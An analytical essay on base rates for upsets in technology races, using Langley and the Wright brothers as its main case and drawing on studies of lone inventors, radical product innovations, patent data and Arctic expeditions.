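In early 1896 the flying machine had no clear favourite, and a reader of Octave Chanute could have made a case for any of four men. Chanute's 1894 survey of the field, *Progress in Flying Machines*, described how quickly engines were getting lighter. The lightest steam engines in use in 1890 had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Lawrence Hargrave, an experimenter in Australia, had since built one at 10.7 pounds, and Maxim one at 8. Later in the decade Chanute told fellow engineers that several able men had taken up the problem around 1888, and the four he named were Maxim,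 Langley, Hargrave and Lilienthal.

Langley's models flew in May 1896, and Lilienthal died that August. By November 1898, when the Army first funded Langley, he was the obvious favourite for anyone who thought flight was possible. The Wrights were not yet in the race, so a forecaster could have included them only under "none of these".

The favourite in the autumn of 1902 is harder to identify. Langley had his reputation and an unfinished machine, while the Wrights had a glider they could steer. Few people knew about the glider, but Chanute did, and he told Langley. According to *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation*, a 2012 article on how the early experimenters shared information, Langley then tried to meet the brothers, who politely avoided him. He evidently thought he could learn from them. The wider public still saw Langley as the leader, but the few people who understood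 the new glider had good reason to doubt that he was. By 9 December 1903, the day after his second crash, hardly anyone would have picked him to win.

Langley was the favourite from about 1898 until at least 1902. Later storytellers exaggerated his position, mostly by leaving out everyone else.

### What people predicted before the result

This report identifies the favourite only from sources whose writers did not yet know the result, because people writing after a race tend to cast as the favourite whichever loser makes the best contrast with the winner. Writers may learn the result well after the event. Chanute published another survey of the field in March 1904, and an editorial note in Today in Science History's *Octave Chanute* points out that people did not yet appreciate the full significance of the Wrights' flight. A 1905 forecast by somebody who had not heard of that flight, or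 did not believe in it, still counts as a forecast.

The most famous prediction from before the flight is an editorial in The New York Times of 9 October 1903, headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its author supposed that mathematicians and mechanics, working together without a break, might produce a flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wrights needed 69 days. (Orville wrote in his diary on 9 October that they had started assembling the machine.)

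The editorial was a terrible forecast, and it is also poor evidence of who the favourite was. Its writer thought it very unlikely that anyone would fly for a very long time, and so wasn't ranking the people who were trying. The same goes for George Melville, chief engineer of the US Navy, who called flying machines "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". To learn whom these sceptics thought the favourite, somebody would have had to ask them who would fly first if anyone did. The editorial does suggest that Langley was the competitor newspaper readers had heard of, since his crash prompted it.

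On 4 June 1896, the editor of the Binghamton Republican, a newspaper in New York State, made a much better guess. According to Crouch's *Kill Devil Hills, 17 December 1903*, the editor thought bicycle makers might well invent the successful aeroplane, because their efforts to build a light, fast machine would probably lead to "an evolution in which wings will play a conspicuous part". That year James Means, editor of the Aeronautical Annual, also linked cycling to flight, arguing that a cyclist and a flyer both have to learn to balance. Lilienthal wrote to say that he agreed. The aeroplane's origin in a bicycle shop was therefore less surprising than it now sounds.

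But the Binghamton editor had picked a trade rather than a particular competitor. If there were 300 bicycle makers and he gave them a 50% chance between them, the average maker's chance would have been one in 600. He had not singled out the Wright brothers in Ohio, who had only begun to build their own bicycles that year.

The editor does look prescient, as Crouch says, but newspapers printed many guesses about flight in the 1890s, and historians have an obvious reason to pick out one that came true. The New York Times editorial is famous because it was absurdly wrong. Both are fun to reprint, and neither is a good guide to what informed people typically expected. To find that out, a researcher would have to choose a set of newspapers and journals and a range of dates, then record every prediction in them.

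### Money, standing and commitment

Competitors can be compared on money (how much they can spend on the attempt), expert standing (how highly specialists rate them) and public commitment (whether a state or another large body has publicly backed them). A competitor can be well ahead on one measure and behind on another.

For the flying machine, these measures give different favourites. Maxim had spent the most money. Langley had the highest scientific standing and, from 1898, the backing of the American army. Ader had the French government's backing until his trials failed. Lilienthal had spent the most time in the air, which none of the three measures covers. Anyone who combined the scores into one number could make almost any of these men the favourite by adjusting the weights, and would be tempted to do so after learning who lost.

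Separate scores are also more useful to a forecaster. Langley scored higher than the Wrights on all three measures but lost, so their race can't show which of his advantages mattered least. With 20 races scored this way, a forecaster could check whether the richest competitor won more often than the most respected one. Someone who favours a particular AI company because of its spending needs only the result about money.

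The Wrights had little money, no fame and no official backing, so they were outsiders on all three measures. They were much less disadvantaged in technical knowledge. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who studies patents, describes the earlier work they could draw on after they wrote to the Smithsonian in 1899. George Cayley had worked out the basic arrangement of fixed wings, body and tail. Alphonse Pénaud had designed a tail that kept a machine stable, Horatio Phillips had developed curved wing sections, and Lilienthal had flown his gliders. By 1899 specialists accepted all of this as normal, though nobody had yet flown under power.

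The brothers also had Chanute's help. They used his book *Progress in Flying Machines* as their starting point, and he became their friend and adviser, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's page of the same title. Wilbur first wrote to him in 1900, and they corresponded for years. In September 1901 Chanute had Wilbur speak to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago about the gliding trials at Kitty Hawk, including the disappointments, and the society printed the lecture.

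Whether the Wrights were outsiders in 1902 depends on who counts as an informed person. They were outsiders until 1908 if every newspaper reader counts, but had stopped being outsiders by the end of the 1902 gliding season if only Chanute's correspondents do. A workable compromise is to count what a diligent reader could have found in print on the date of judgement, which includes Wilbur's lecture but excludes the private letters. In early 1902 such a reader would have known of the Wrights as two serious experimenters whose gliders produced far less lift than expected from the accepted tables, and would still have ranked them well behind Langley. By that test they were outsiders, though hardly amateurs.

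### An invention made in the open

The brothers caught up so fast because the people ahead of them published their work. Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, compares the early experimenters with programmers who write software together and let anyone use it. The experimenters shared what they learned through journals, clubs, letters and visits, and copied each other's designs. They treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents from before 1900 more like publications than claims to property. *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives a similar account and mentions clubs in countries as far apart as Germany, Japan and New Zealand.

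Peter Meyer, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, had earlier tried to explain why people would behave like this. His *Network of Tinkerers* models people who want to improve a technology for reasons of their own and see no way to make money from it. They do better by sharing than by working alone, because each can concentrate on the part they are best placed to work on. They also gain from agreeing on standard designs and terms. The arrangement lasts until one of them sees a profitable product. That person may then leave the network, do research privately and found a company.

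The Wrights fit this model well. They drew freely on others' published work, and in 1901 Wilbur presented his own results to an audience of engineers. By 1903 they were applying for a patent, and after 1905 they hid the machine.

*Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* gives a different account, in which the Europeans collaborated while the Americans competed fiercely and suffered from a lack of information. The claim about competition is reasonable for the Wrights after 1902, when they avoided even Langley, but the lack of information is hard to reconcile with the help they got from the Smithsonian and Chanute.

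The record of each race should include how openly competitors shared their results, because this changes what the other scores mean. When everyone publishes, a favourite's money buys equipment and staff but no special knowledge, so an outsider can start with almost the same knowledge. If the leaders keep their results secret, an outsider would first have to repeat their work.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

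Even with the favourite settled, the result of the race depends on what counts as winning.

| What counts as winning | Winner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First controlled, powered flight with a person aboard | The Wrights, 17 December 1903 | An upset, whether the date of judgement is 1898 or early 1902 |
| First practical aircraft | The Wrights, 5 October 1905 | An upset from the same dates; no upset from early 1905, when Langley's project was over |
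| First flight from wheels before official observers | Alberto Santos-Dumont, autumn 1906 | Langley lost, but to a man already famous for his airships |
| Leader of the industry in 1914 | France among countries, Curtiss among American makers | The Wrights, well ahead in 1908, lost their lead |

In the first two rows, the Wright brothers are outsiders who won, and in the last they are leaders who lost. People could use their story equally well to argue that underdogs win or that early leaders get overtaken.

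The 1914 result is less clear-cut than the others because it lists a country and a company instead of one winner. There is little doubt that Europe had pulled ahead. *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* attributes America's decline to fierce competition and a lack of information among its experimenters. Lemley blames the patents and says the Wrights' lawsuits delayed better aircraft by over a decade, but the suits lasted only eight years, from 1909 to 1917. Meyer (2025), in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, finds no obvious sign that the suits affected the number of American aviation patents relative to other countries. This is only weak evidence against Lemley, since a builder deterred by the suits would not necessarily show up in a count of patents.

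Meyer also describes how easily competitors could enter. A wave of new aeroplane makers started up across the industrialised countries in 1908, most of them without a collection of patents. Being first gave the Wrights little that could keep these companies out.

### When several people invent the same thing

Looking for a single winner may be a mistake. Lemley argues that almost all significant inventions came from two or more teams working independently at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Six people independently developed the telescope in 1608 and 1609. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other, and engineers in Britain and Germany developed the jet engine at roughly the same time.

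Lemley gives several reasons why different people often arrive at the same invention. A new demand or a newly cheap component reaches many inventors at once. Most inventions are also small steps from existing knowledge, so people who have read the same things tend to see the same next step. The exceptions he finds are mostly accidents, such as the mould that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin. He accepts only the photocopier as a case of one person deliberately inventing something nobody else was close to.

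Lemley relies partly on 148 examples of simultaneous invention that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922. Like a list of upsets, their list leaves out the other cases, so it can't be used to work out what share of inventions were simultaneous. Lemley also reports that in 90% to 98% of modern patent suits the defendant had invented independently. But patent suits only cover inventions that somebody thought worth fighting over, probably because more than one company was using them.

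His case histories are more convincing, because he chose inventions famous for having one inventor and found others at work on nearly all of them. But some of the inventions he counts as made at "roughly the same time" were years apart. Walter Hunt, for example, invented a sewing machine ten years before Elias Howe, who usually gets the credit.

The aeroplane is one of Lemley's weaker examples of simultaneity. He shows that the Wrights built on other people's work, and he credits them with one critical improvement, the combination of wing twisting and a movable rudder. He names nobody who had got that far independently by 1903. Meyer's patent data give him some support, because the share of new aeronautical patents that were for fixed wings, rather than balloons or other designs, rose fastest from 1903 to 1905, before most people had heard of the Wrights' flights. But Chanute was describing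 the Wrights' gliders to the French in 1903, so the Wrights themselves may have caused part of the shift.

If Lemley is even partly right, a count of races should record the runner-up and the margin as well as the winner. Recording only that Bell won the telephone race omits how close Gray came. A favourite that loses by a day may have deserved its rating, and giving it a 60% chance was probably reasonable. A favourite that is still far from the goal three years after someone else reached it was probably overrated.

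The winner's margin is the time that the next competitor would have needed to succeed. The nine days between Langley's last crash and the flight at Kitty Hawk make the race look very close, but they don't measure that margin, because they separate a failure from a success. Santos-Dumont made his short flights nearly three years after Kitty Hawk, and nobody matched the Wrights' control until after Wilbur flew in France in 1908. The Wrights' win was unusually clear by Lemley's standards.

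### Which races people remember

The rule is to admit races regardless of who won them, because people retell upsets more often than expected victories, which can make upsets seem much more common than they are. Suppose the favourite won 80 races out of 100, and people still tell the story of half the upsets but only a tenth of the favourites' wins. They would remember 10 upsets and 8 wins by favourites, so anyone counting from memory would put the upset rate at 56%, when the true figure is 20%.

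Hindsight also changes who is called the favourite and who the outsider in each story. Langley's $50,000 grant in 1898 was a bet by one Army board, which might reasonably have paid that much for a one-in-ten chance of a flying machine. After the Wrights won, the grant looked like proof that everyone had been certain of Langley. An upset makes a better story when the loser is presented as a strong favourite, so a list of famous upsets probably includes some races that never had one.

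People can also misremember an upset as a win for the favourite. Thomas Edison's early film device ran the strip past the light without stopping, and audiences saw a blur. Francis Jenkins built a projector that held each picture still for a fraction of a second, and Lemley says the film industry grew from that design. Jenkins's financial backer stole the prototype from his house and sold it to a theatre chain, which marketed it as the Edison Vitascope because Edison was famous. The public credited Edison, although the lesser-known Jenkins had won. Such cases are probably too rare to cancel the bias towards upsets, but nobody seems to have counted them.

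The safest way to avoid both problems is to start from a list that somebody drew up without regard to who won. The list could include all the prizes offered by one organisation, or all the product generations in one industry. Races that nobody won should stay on the list, since a forecaster at the start could not have known to leave them out.

### Everyone who was trying

The usual story of the aeroplane has two competitors, a fuller one has about seven, and Meyer's data contain far more. He has collected about 14,000 aeronautical patents filed in some 20 countries between 1880 and 1918, along with thousands of publications. The work is preliminary, and about 40% of the patents are additions to earlier ones or repeat filings in another country. Aeronautical patents grew by 5% to 7% a year until about 1905, roughly as fast as patents in general, then more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910.

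Meyer also groups people by the year in which they first filed a patent or appeared in the aeronautical literature. His figures cover more than 270 newcomers between 1880 and 1905, and as far as he can tell, just under a third were engineers. Across the whole period, the others included dentists, vets, jewellers, farmers and clergymen. Companies applied for fewer than 2% of the patents before 1906.

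Most of the possible winners of the race to build a flying machine were outsiders, which changes what the Wrights' win is evidence of. Almost everyone in the field was an individual paying their own way, and only one or two projects were well funded. Nothing like an aircraft company existed for the Wrights to beat.

Each competitor's chance of winning also depends on how many competitors are counted. One winner among seven is a rate of 14%, and one among 270 is about 0.4%. The count of 270 is certainly too high, because more than half of the patents before 1900 were for balloons and airships, and some of the people in Meyer's data only wrote articles or were the subject of one. The count of seven leaves out people who tried but whom historians have not found interesting. A careful count would give both figures.

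Nobody could have picked the Wrights out of this crowd in 1899, when they were just starting. Explanations of their success make picking them sound easier than it was. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter from a history of aerodynamics published for the centenary, gives the same reason as the brothers did, that they worked on control before the engine, and calls them "marvelously clear and pioneering thinkers". But a backer looking for that approach in the mid-1890s would have gone to Lilienthal, Pilcher or Chanute. For most of the Wrights' other traits, nobody has counted the people who had them and failed.

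In Meyer's figures, most of the many people who entered the field between 1908 and 1910 seem to have filed one patent, perhaps in several countries, and then disappeared from the record. They arrived after the first flight, and many probably hoped to profit from it, so they are not a fair sample of the people who were trying to build a flying machine in 1900.

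## How often outsiders introduce major inventions and products

Several researchers have listed major inventions or products and then looked up who was behind each one. They chose the entries for their importance, regardless of who made them, so the lists mostly avoid the bias of counting famous upsets. But the lists include only winners. Without named rivals, such as the competitors for a prize, the researchers could not say whom informed people had expected to win. As an approximate measure of upsets, they counted how often the winner was a lone inventor, a small company or a newcomer to the industry.

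### Sixty inventions of the early twentieth century

John Jewkes, an economist at Oxford, compiled the best-known list with two colleagues. Their book first appeared in 1958, and the second edition, *The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1969), includes summaries of the original case histories. Jewkes had set out the main results in a short article of the same name, FEE's *The Sources of Invention* (1958). (FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, is an American group that promotes free markets. It reprinted the article from a bank's review.)

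Jewkes's group studied the origins of about sixty inventions, from air conditioning to xerography, and classified more than half as individual inventions. They chose the inventions as a fair cross-section of fifty years of technical progress. Jewkes wanted to test the common 1950s opinion that the lone inventor belonged to the nineteenth century and that the laboratories of large firms now did most of the useful inventing.

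Two musicians did the groundwork for Kodachrome colour film. A British watch repairer invented the self-winding wristwatch. The inventor of the gyrocompass was a young man interested in art and exploration who was neither a scientist nor a sailor. Firms of small or moderate size produced other inventions, including cellophane tape and the polyester fibre Terylene. Very large firms produced nylon, the transistor and Freon refrigerants.

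Jewkes called an invention individual if people working on their own behalf, without a research institution behind them, had done much of the pioneering work. He also included people whose employers, such as universities, left them free to choose their work. This is a reasonable definition of independence, but it doesn't distinguish outsiders from insiders. A famous professor with a good laboratory would qualify. Langley probably would too, since he decided for himself what to work on. The aeroplane would therefore have been an individual invention whether Langley or the Wrights had flown first.

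The count also covers only the early life of each invention, because Jewkes studied invention and left out development, the later work of improving an idea and bringing it to market. With the cotton picker, individuals took their ideas far enough for large firms to buy or license the patents, and the firms continued the work. The figure is therefore much more useful for predicting where the next important idea will come from than for predicting who will have a working product on sale.

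Deciding who did "much of the pioneering work" also takes judgement. Jewkes thought that individuals probably deserved more credit than companies for automatic transmissions, though both had contributed. He admitted that some cases could not be classified, such as those where a government laboratory, a company, university scientists and private inventors had all done something important. If the total was only a little above half, classifying a few cases differently would have reversed the result.

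Jewkes was not neutral about the answer, either. The rest of the FEE article warns that putting scientists into large institutions may stifle original minds. This doesn't make his histories wrong, but someone with the opposite view might have sorted the hard cases differently. A better check would be to have several people classify the same histories independently and see how often they agree.

### Household and office products since 1851

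In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) made a more careful count, of products on sale instead of inventions. The two marketing professors wanted to test the belief that established companies rarely introduce the products that make their own obsolete. Most of the evidence for this belief came from case studies of single industries, and they suspected that people notice a large company's fall more readily than its continued success.

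Their definitions are stricter than Jewkes's. An incumbent is a firm that made or sold the previous generation of the product when the new one came out, and an entrant is a firm that did not. A radical innovation is a product that uses a substantially different core technology from its predecessor and benefits users substantially more. The innovator is the firm that first sold it, regardless of who had the idea.

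The researchers began with a 1994 list of consumer durables and office products. They kept the 49 categories that sold more than a million units that year and had gone through at least one big change of core technology. From histories and old periodicals, they picked the most significant innovations in each category since 1850, 93 in all. Nine assistants and one of the researchers spent four years looking up which firm first sold each innovation and how many people the firm employed at the time. They wanted at least two independent published sources for each fact, written as close to the event as possible.

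They found reliable information for 64 of the 93 products. Three experts then rated each product from 1 to 9 on how different its technology was and on how much more it offered users. Fifty-three products averaged 5 or more on both scales, and these are the radical innovations in the main results.

The published results are percentages, but with only 53 products it is possible to recover the counts behind them:

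| | Small or medium firm (up to 2,500 employees) | Large firm | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | 22 (42%) | 6 (11%) | 28 (53%) |
| Incumbent | 9 (17%) | 16 (30%) | 25 (47%) |
| All | 31 (58%) | 22 (42%) | 53 |

Over the whole period, entrants and incumbents introduced about the same number of radical innovations, but the entrants' share fell from 73% before the Second World War to 26% after it. The share introduced by small and medium firms also fell, from 83% to 26%.

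The 64 products include some famous victories by small companies. Carl Benz sold the first petrol car in 1888, and MITS sold the first desktop computer in 1975. But Philips already made tape recorders when it was joint first with the compact disc player, and General Electric already dominated the market for ordinary light bulbs when it introduced the fluorescent lamp in 1938.

### Entrants that were not underdogs

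Not every entrant was an underdog, since 6 of the 28 were large firms. Raytheon, which sold the first microwave oven in 1953, was probably one of them. It was new to kitchen appliances, but it already made military electronics and was much larger than the Wright brothers' bicycle shop.

Not every incumbent was a favourite. Nine of the 25 incumbents were small or medium firms, including the Haloid Company, which made photographic copiers. Haloid took up Chester Carlson's idea for a dry copier after larger companies, including Kodak, had turned it down. It could not afford the development on its own and relied on the research institute Battelle and a grant from the US Army Signal Corps. It put the machine on sale in 1951 and later renamed itself Xerox. Haloid counts as an incumbent because it already sold copiers, but few people in 1946 would have expected it to beat Kodak.

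Xerography is also on Jewkes's list, where Carlson's work would make it an individual invention. So the same machine can count as a win for a lone inventor in one study and for an incumbent in the other. Similarly, Jewkes credits the crucial early invention in magnetic recording to an independent worker, while Chandy and Tellis credit the first reel-to-reel tape player to AEG, a German electrical company. Both counts are right about these machines, because many inventions pass from an individual to a company on the way to the market. This is one reason the two studies can't be averaged.

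Small and medium entrants, the firms most like the Wright brothers, introduced 42% of the radical innovations overall. Chandy and Tellis do not divide that figure by period, but their other totals imply that these entrants introduced at most 5 of the 23 post-war innovations, or 22%. Large firms introduced only 5 of the pre-war innovations, so at least one of the 6 large entrants must have been post-war. There were only 6 post-war entrants in total, so at most 5 of them were small or medium.

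### How much 53 products can prove

Entrants introduced 28 of the 53 products. The only whole numbers that fit the published percentages for the two periods are 22 out of 30 before the war and 6 out of 23 after it:

22 ÷ 30 = 73.3% and 6 ÷ 23 = 26.1%

If these products were a random sample from a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the entrants' share would run from about 56% to 86% before the war and from about 13% to 46% after it. The intervals come from Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall, which was probably between 20 and 66 percentage points. A forecaster who starts from the post-war figure of 26% should allow for a true share as low as one in eight or as high as nearly one in two.

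Chandy and Tellis express more confidence than these numbers support. They put the probability that chance produced the incumbents' post-war majority at less than one in 10,000. But if entrants and incumbents had been equally likely to introduce each product, a split of 17 to 6 or wider would occur about 3.5% of the time. Chandy and Tellis also report that small and medium firms' overall lead over large ones is highly significant, but an even chance would produce a split of 31 to 22 or wider about 27% of the time.

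The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each product as a separate trial. Sony, Philips and Sharp account for 8 of the 31 post-war products on the full list of 64, counting one that Sony and Philips introduced together. If these companies kept innovating for the same reasons each time, the 23 radical post-war innovations provide less evidence than 23 unrelated ones would.

Missing records could have shifted the result as well. Chandy and Tellis had to drop 29 of their 93 innovations, and information on obscure companies is usually harder to find than information on famous ones. If eight of the missing products were radical post-war innovations by entrants, the entrants' share would rise from 26% to 14 out of 31, or 45%. The reversal would then look much milder. (The figure of eight is invented, and the dropped products might equally have come from incumbents.)

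The paper's claim that its sample has no survival bias holds for companies, since it includes ones that later died, but not for product categories. Each category had to be selling over a million units in 1994, so the list contains no failures. A forecaster can use it to learn who introduced the products that succeeded, but not what share of entrants' attempts succeeded.

It also doesn't show who led afterwards, because Chandy and Tellis credit only the first seller. They note that many incumbents may wait for an entrant to test the market and then follow with their own product. MITS was first with the desktop computer but did not lead the industry for long.

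The authors conclude that incumbents do relatively worse in the United States than in Europe and Japan, which they had expected because American venture capital makes it easier to start a company. Their figures hardly support this conclusion, since entrants introduced 18 of the 33 American innovations (55%) and 10 of the 20 others (50%).

### Why incumbents may have done better after the war

Chandy and Tellis think technology became too complex for most small companies to master. A large firm could pay for laboratories and specialists, survive a failed project and keep a new product going until people started to buy it. Tellis had earlier estimated that this wait averaged nearly 18 years for products introduced before the war and about 6 for later ones.

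They also think large companies got better at organising themselves. By the mid-1950s many American corporations had split into divisions with their own profits and losses, and a division with no stake in the old product had little reason to protect it. In Japan, the watchmaker Hattori-Seiko had two divisions develop rival designs, and in 1969 the winning design became the first quartz watch with hands.

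The paper presents this discussion as exploratory because it had no precise measures of how the companies worked inside. It does examine whether large firms' later products were merely small improvements. In a statistical model of all 64 products, large firms' innovations were less radical than the others in the early years but more radical in recent ones. However, the model explains only about a fifth of the variation in how radical the products were rated.

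The kind of product may also have changed. Many pre-war items on the list, such as the electric washer and the vacuum cleaner, replaced hand tools or simple mechanical devices. A maker of washtubs knew nothing about electric motors, so its experience was of little use. Many post-war items replaced one electronic device with another. Philips sold the first cassette player in 1964 and the first laser disc player in 1978 before it helped to introduce the compact disc, and much of what it had learned about recorded sound and pictures probably carried over. If this explanation is right, how well incumbents did in any period would depend on whether the new technology used their existing skills. For a forecast, it would then be more useful to know how much the favourite would have to relearn than when the race took place.

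### The chance of one small company

Chandy and Tellis's data also allow a rough estimate of the chance per competitor. In the years for which they had census figures, large firms made up between 0.04% (in 1909) and 0.22% (in 1967) of American manufacturers.

Take an invented economy with 100,000 manufacturers. At the 1909 proportion, 40 of them are large and 99,960 are small or medium. Before the war, small and medium firms introduced 25 of the 30 radical innovations, and large firms 5. Each firm's average chance of introducing the next one is then

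- for a large firm, (5 ÷ 30) ÷ 40, or about 1 in 240;
- for a small or medium firm, (25 ÷ 30) ÷ 99,960, or about 1 in 120,000.

Smaller firms won five times out of six, but each large firm was about 500 times as likely to win as each smaller one. By the same calculation, the ratio rose to more than 1,100 after the war. With 250 large firms, the most that the 0.25% limit allows, each large firm had a chance of about 1 in 340 and each smaller firm about 1 in 380,000.

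These ratios exaggerate the disadvantage of a small company that is competing, because most small manufacturers made goods such as bread, bricks or shirts and were not trying to introduce a major invention. Suppose that after the war only one smaller firm in a thousand was trying to introduce a given product, and that all 250 large firms were. About 100 smaller firms would then share a 26% chance, or 0.26% each, while each large firm would have 0.30%, so the large firms' advantage would almost disappear. If only 25 of the large firms were trying, each would have about 3%, roughly eleven times the chance of a smaller competitor.

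The ratio could be close to 1 or in the hundreds, depending on how many firms of each size were trying, and nobody has counted them. A safer conclusion is that each competitor had a small chance of winning.

A forecaster naming one company would usually do better to pick an incumbent, because there are fewer of them. If five companies made the previous product and shared the incumbents' post-war 74%, each would have about a 15% chance on average. An entrant picked at random from a hundred would have about a 0.25% chance. Even in the pre-war period, when entrants won most of the time, the chances with the same number of companies would be about 5% for each incumbent and 0.7% for each entrant.

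### Patents and the move into laboratories

The product count doesn't show when the change in who innovates began, because Chandy and Tellis chose World War II as their dividing line and none of their 64 products first went on sale between 1943 and 1951. Patents, a much larger source, suggest that the change began earlier.

Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Decline of the Independent Inventor*, followed American inventors from the late nineteenth century into the twentieth. They sampled about 6,600 patents from periods around 1870, 1890 and 1910. To follow whole careers, they collected the patents of the 561 sampled inventors whose surnames began with B for 25 years on either side, just over 6,000 patents. They also studied "great inventors", people with an entry in the *Dictionary of American Biography*.

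In the nineteenth century a talented inventor could make a living by selling patents. Thomas Blanchard, for example, invented a lathe for making gunstocks and leased it to gunmakers in other regions, and to makers of tool handles and wheel spokes. Over time, the most productive inventors increasingly formed lasting ties with one company. The researchers think this happened because inventing came to require more money and training, and because investors wanted inventors to have a reputation before backing them. Patents per head in the United States peaked around 1900 and then began a long decline.

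In the Northeast, inventors with ties to companies seem to have become employees of big firms, while in the Midwest they more often became partners in companies named after them. An inventor who owned a small company might still count as an individual under Jewkes's definition, but a study that looked only at whether a company held the patent would classify the same person as corporate. Part of the decline of the independent inventor may therefore have been a move from selling patents to starting companies, many of which would still have been outsiders.

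Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, digitised records of about 1.6 million American patents and linked the inventors to the census and the companies to surveys of industrial research laboratories. They found that in the early 1920s, teams of engineers rapidly began to replace the craftsmen who had dominated invention. Companies and their laboratories account for almost all the growth in teamwork between 1920 and 1945. Before then, people who invented together were often from the same family, so two brothers with a workshop were much more common in 1903 than forty years later.

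Hartog and colleagues also checked whether the new laboratories made only small improvements. The Patent Office gives every patent codes for the technologies it involves, and a patent counts as novel if no earlier one has the same combination. The share of patents that combined broad fields in a new way fell in the late nineteenth century, then rose quickly from 1920 to 1950. Laboratories produced more than their share of these patents, especially when teams did the work. At least for the early years of corporate research, this is evidence against the common belief that lone inventors have the radical ideas and companies refine them. The researchers accept that the belief may fit the period after the Second World War better, and by their measure the most novel combinations became rarer again from the 1950s.

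The measure is limited because a new combination of codes may be useless, and a very valuable invention may use a familiar one. The data also understate the laboratories' role, because the surveys covered mainly prominent laboratories, and the researchers could match only 2,504 of 7,990 to companies in the patent records.

These findings conflict with Jewkes's view that historians had exaggerated the difference between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, because the difference looks large for ordinary patents. His count could still be right, since the inventions he counted date from roughly 1900 to 1950, and most of the pre-war products that Chandy and Tellis studied also came from small firms. Individuals may have kept producing many of the famous inventions for a generation after companies had taken over most routine inventing. If so, his figure of "more than half" applies to a period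 that was ending when he wrote.

Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, compared lone inventors with teams, using a more recent set of over half a million patents. People who worked alone, especially those without an organisation behind them, were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a very poor invention. This counts against the popular defence that working alone is a gamble that brings more failures but also more great successes. The result is about the chance per patent, however, so lone inventors can still produce many breakthroughs in total if there are enough of them.

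*Sources and Financial Consequences of Radical Innovation* (Alina Sorescu, Rajesh Chandy and Jaideep Prabhu, 2003) found that a minority of firms introduced a large majority of radical new drugs. Similarly, Sony and Philips recur among the post-war consumer products. The drug finding is weaker evidence about incumbents than about repeated success, because it does not show that the same firms had led with the previous treatment for each disease.

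### Which rate to start from

For an expensive modern technology, the post-war figures are a better starting point than the 150-year averages. About one in four post-war radical innovations came from an entrant, and at most about one in five came from an entrant that was also small or medium-sized. A cautious forecaster would allow a wide range around both figures, for the reasons already given and because the newest product on the list is a digital television from 1998. Nearly all the products are physical goods, which need factories and distributors. The rate could be higher for software, which needs neither.

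The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as before. Jewkes's result has no interval because he chose his inventions by judgement and reported only that the share was above half.

| Source | Sample | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewkes, in FEE | About 60 inventions, roughly 1900–1950 | More than 50% | Inventions mainly by individuals, including people in universities who chose their own work |
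| Chandy and Tellis | 53 radical innovations, 1851–1998 | 53% (40–66%) | First seller was an entrant of any size |
| Chandy and Tellis | The 30 from before the war | 73% (56–86%) | First seller was an entrant of any size |
| Chandy and Tellis | The 23 from after the war | 26% (13–46%) | First seller was an entrant of any size |
| Chandy and Tellis | The 30 from before the war | 83% (66–93%) | First seller was a small or medium firm, entrant or incumbent |
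| Chandy and Tellis | The 23 from after the war | 26% (13–46%) | First seller was a small or medium firm, entrant or incumbent |
| Chandy and Tellis | All 53 | 42% (29–55%) | First seller was a small or medium entrant |
| Chandy and Tellis | All 53 | 11% (5–23%) | First seller was a large entrant |
| Calculated from Chandy and Tellis | The 23 from after the war | At most 22% | First seller was a small or medium entrant |
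| Hartog and colleagues | US patents, 1920–1945 | Almost all | Part of the growth in teamwork that came from companies and laboratories |

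## How often the favourite wins prizes, expeditions and state contests

The product counts record the firm that came first but not the firms it beat. Prizes, expeditions and contests between states are closer to the Wrights' situation, because people could name the competitors in advance and judge which looked strongest. Nobody seems to have published a dataset of such contests that records who the favourite was beforehand, but two studies have counted something similar, one for Arctic expeditions and one for cash prizes in science.

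### Government and private expeditions in the Arctic

*Public versus Private Initiative in Arctic Exploration* (Karpoff, 2001) compares 35 government and 57 private expeditions that sought the Northwest Passage, the North Pole and other Arctic discoveries between 1818 and 1909. Although the government expeditions were better funded, they suffered most of the tragedies, and private expeditions made most of the major discoveries.

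Since 62% of the expeditions were private, "most of the discoveries" would not mean much by itself. University of Washington's *Research on arctic expeditions suggests private sector may be better suited* (1999), a press release about the study, goes further and calls the private share disproportionately high. An earlier version of the paper, in which Karpoff gives more of the figures, supplies most of this comparison:

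| | Government | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per expedition | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Deaths as a share of the crew | 8.9% | 6.0% |
| Average number of ships used | 1.63 | 1.15 |
| Average number of ships lost | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Long expeditions crippled by scurvy | 47% | 13% |
| Led by the person who initiated it | 26% | 77% |

(The last row comes from a summary by AIER, an American free-market institute. Ships are for ship-based expeditions only, and "long" means over a year.)

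The first row makes governments look much worse than the second does. Government expeditions lost over six times as many men on average, but they also took far more men, and the share who died was only about one and a half times as high. AIER wrongly calls the six-to-one ratio a difference in death rates. Similarly, governments lost about a third of their ships and private backers about a fifth. The difference in scurvy is harder to explain by expedition size, and suggests that government expeditions were slower to learn how to live in the Arctic.

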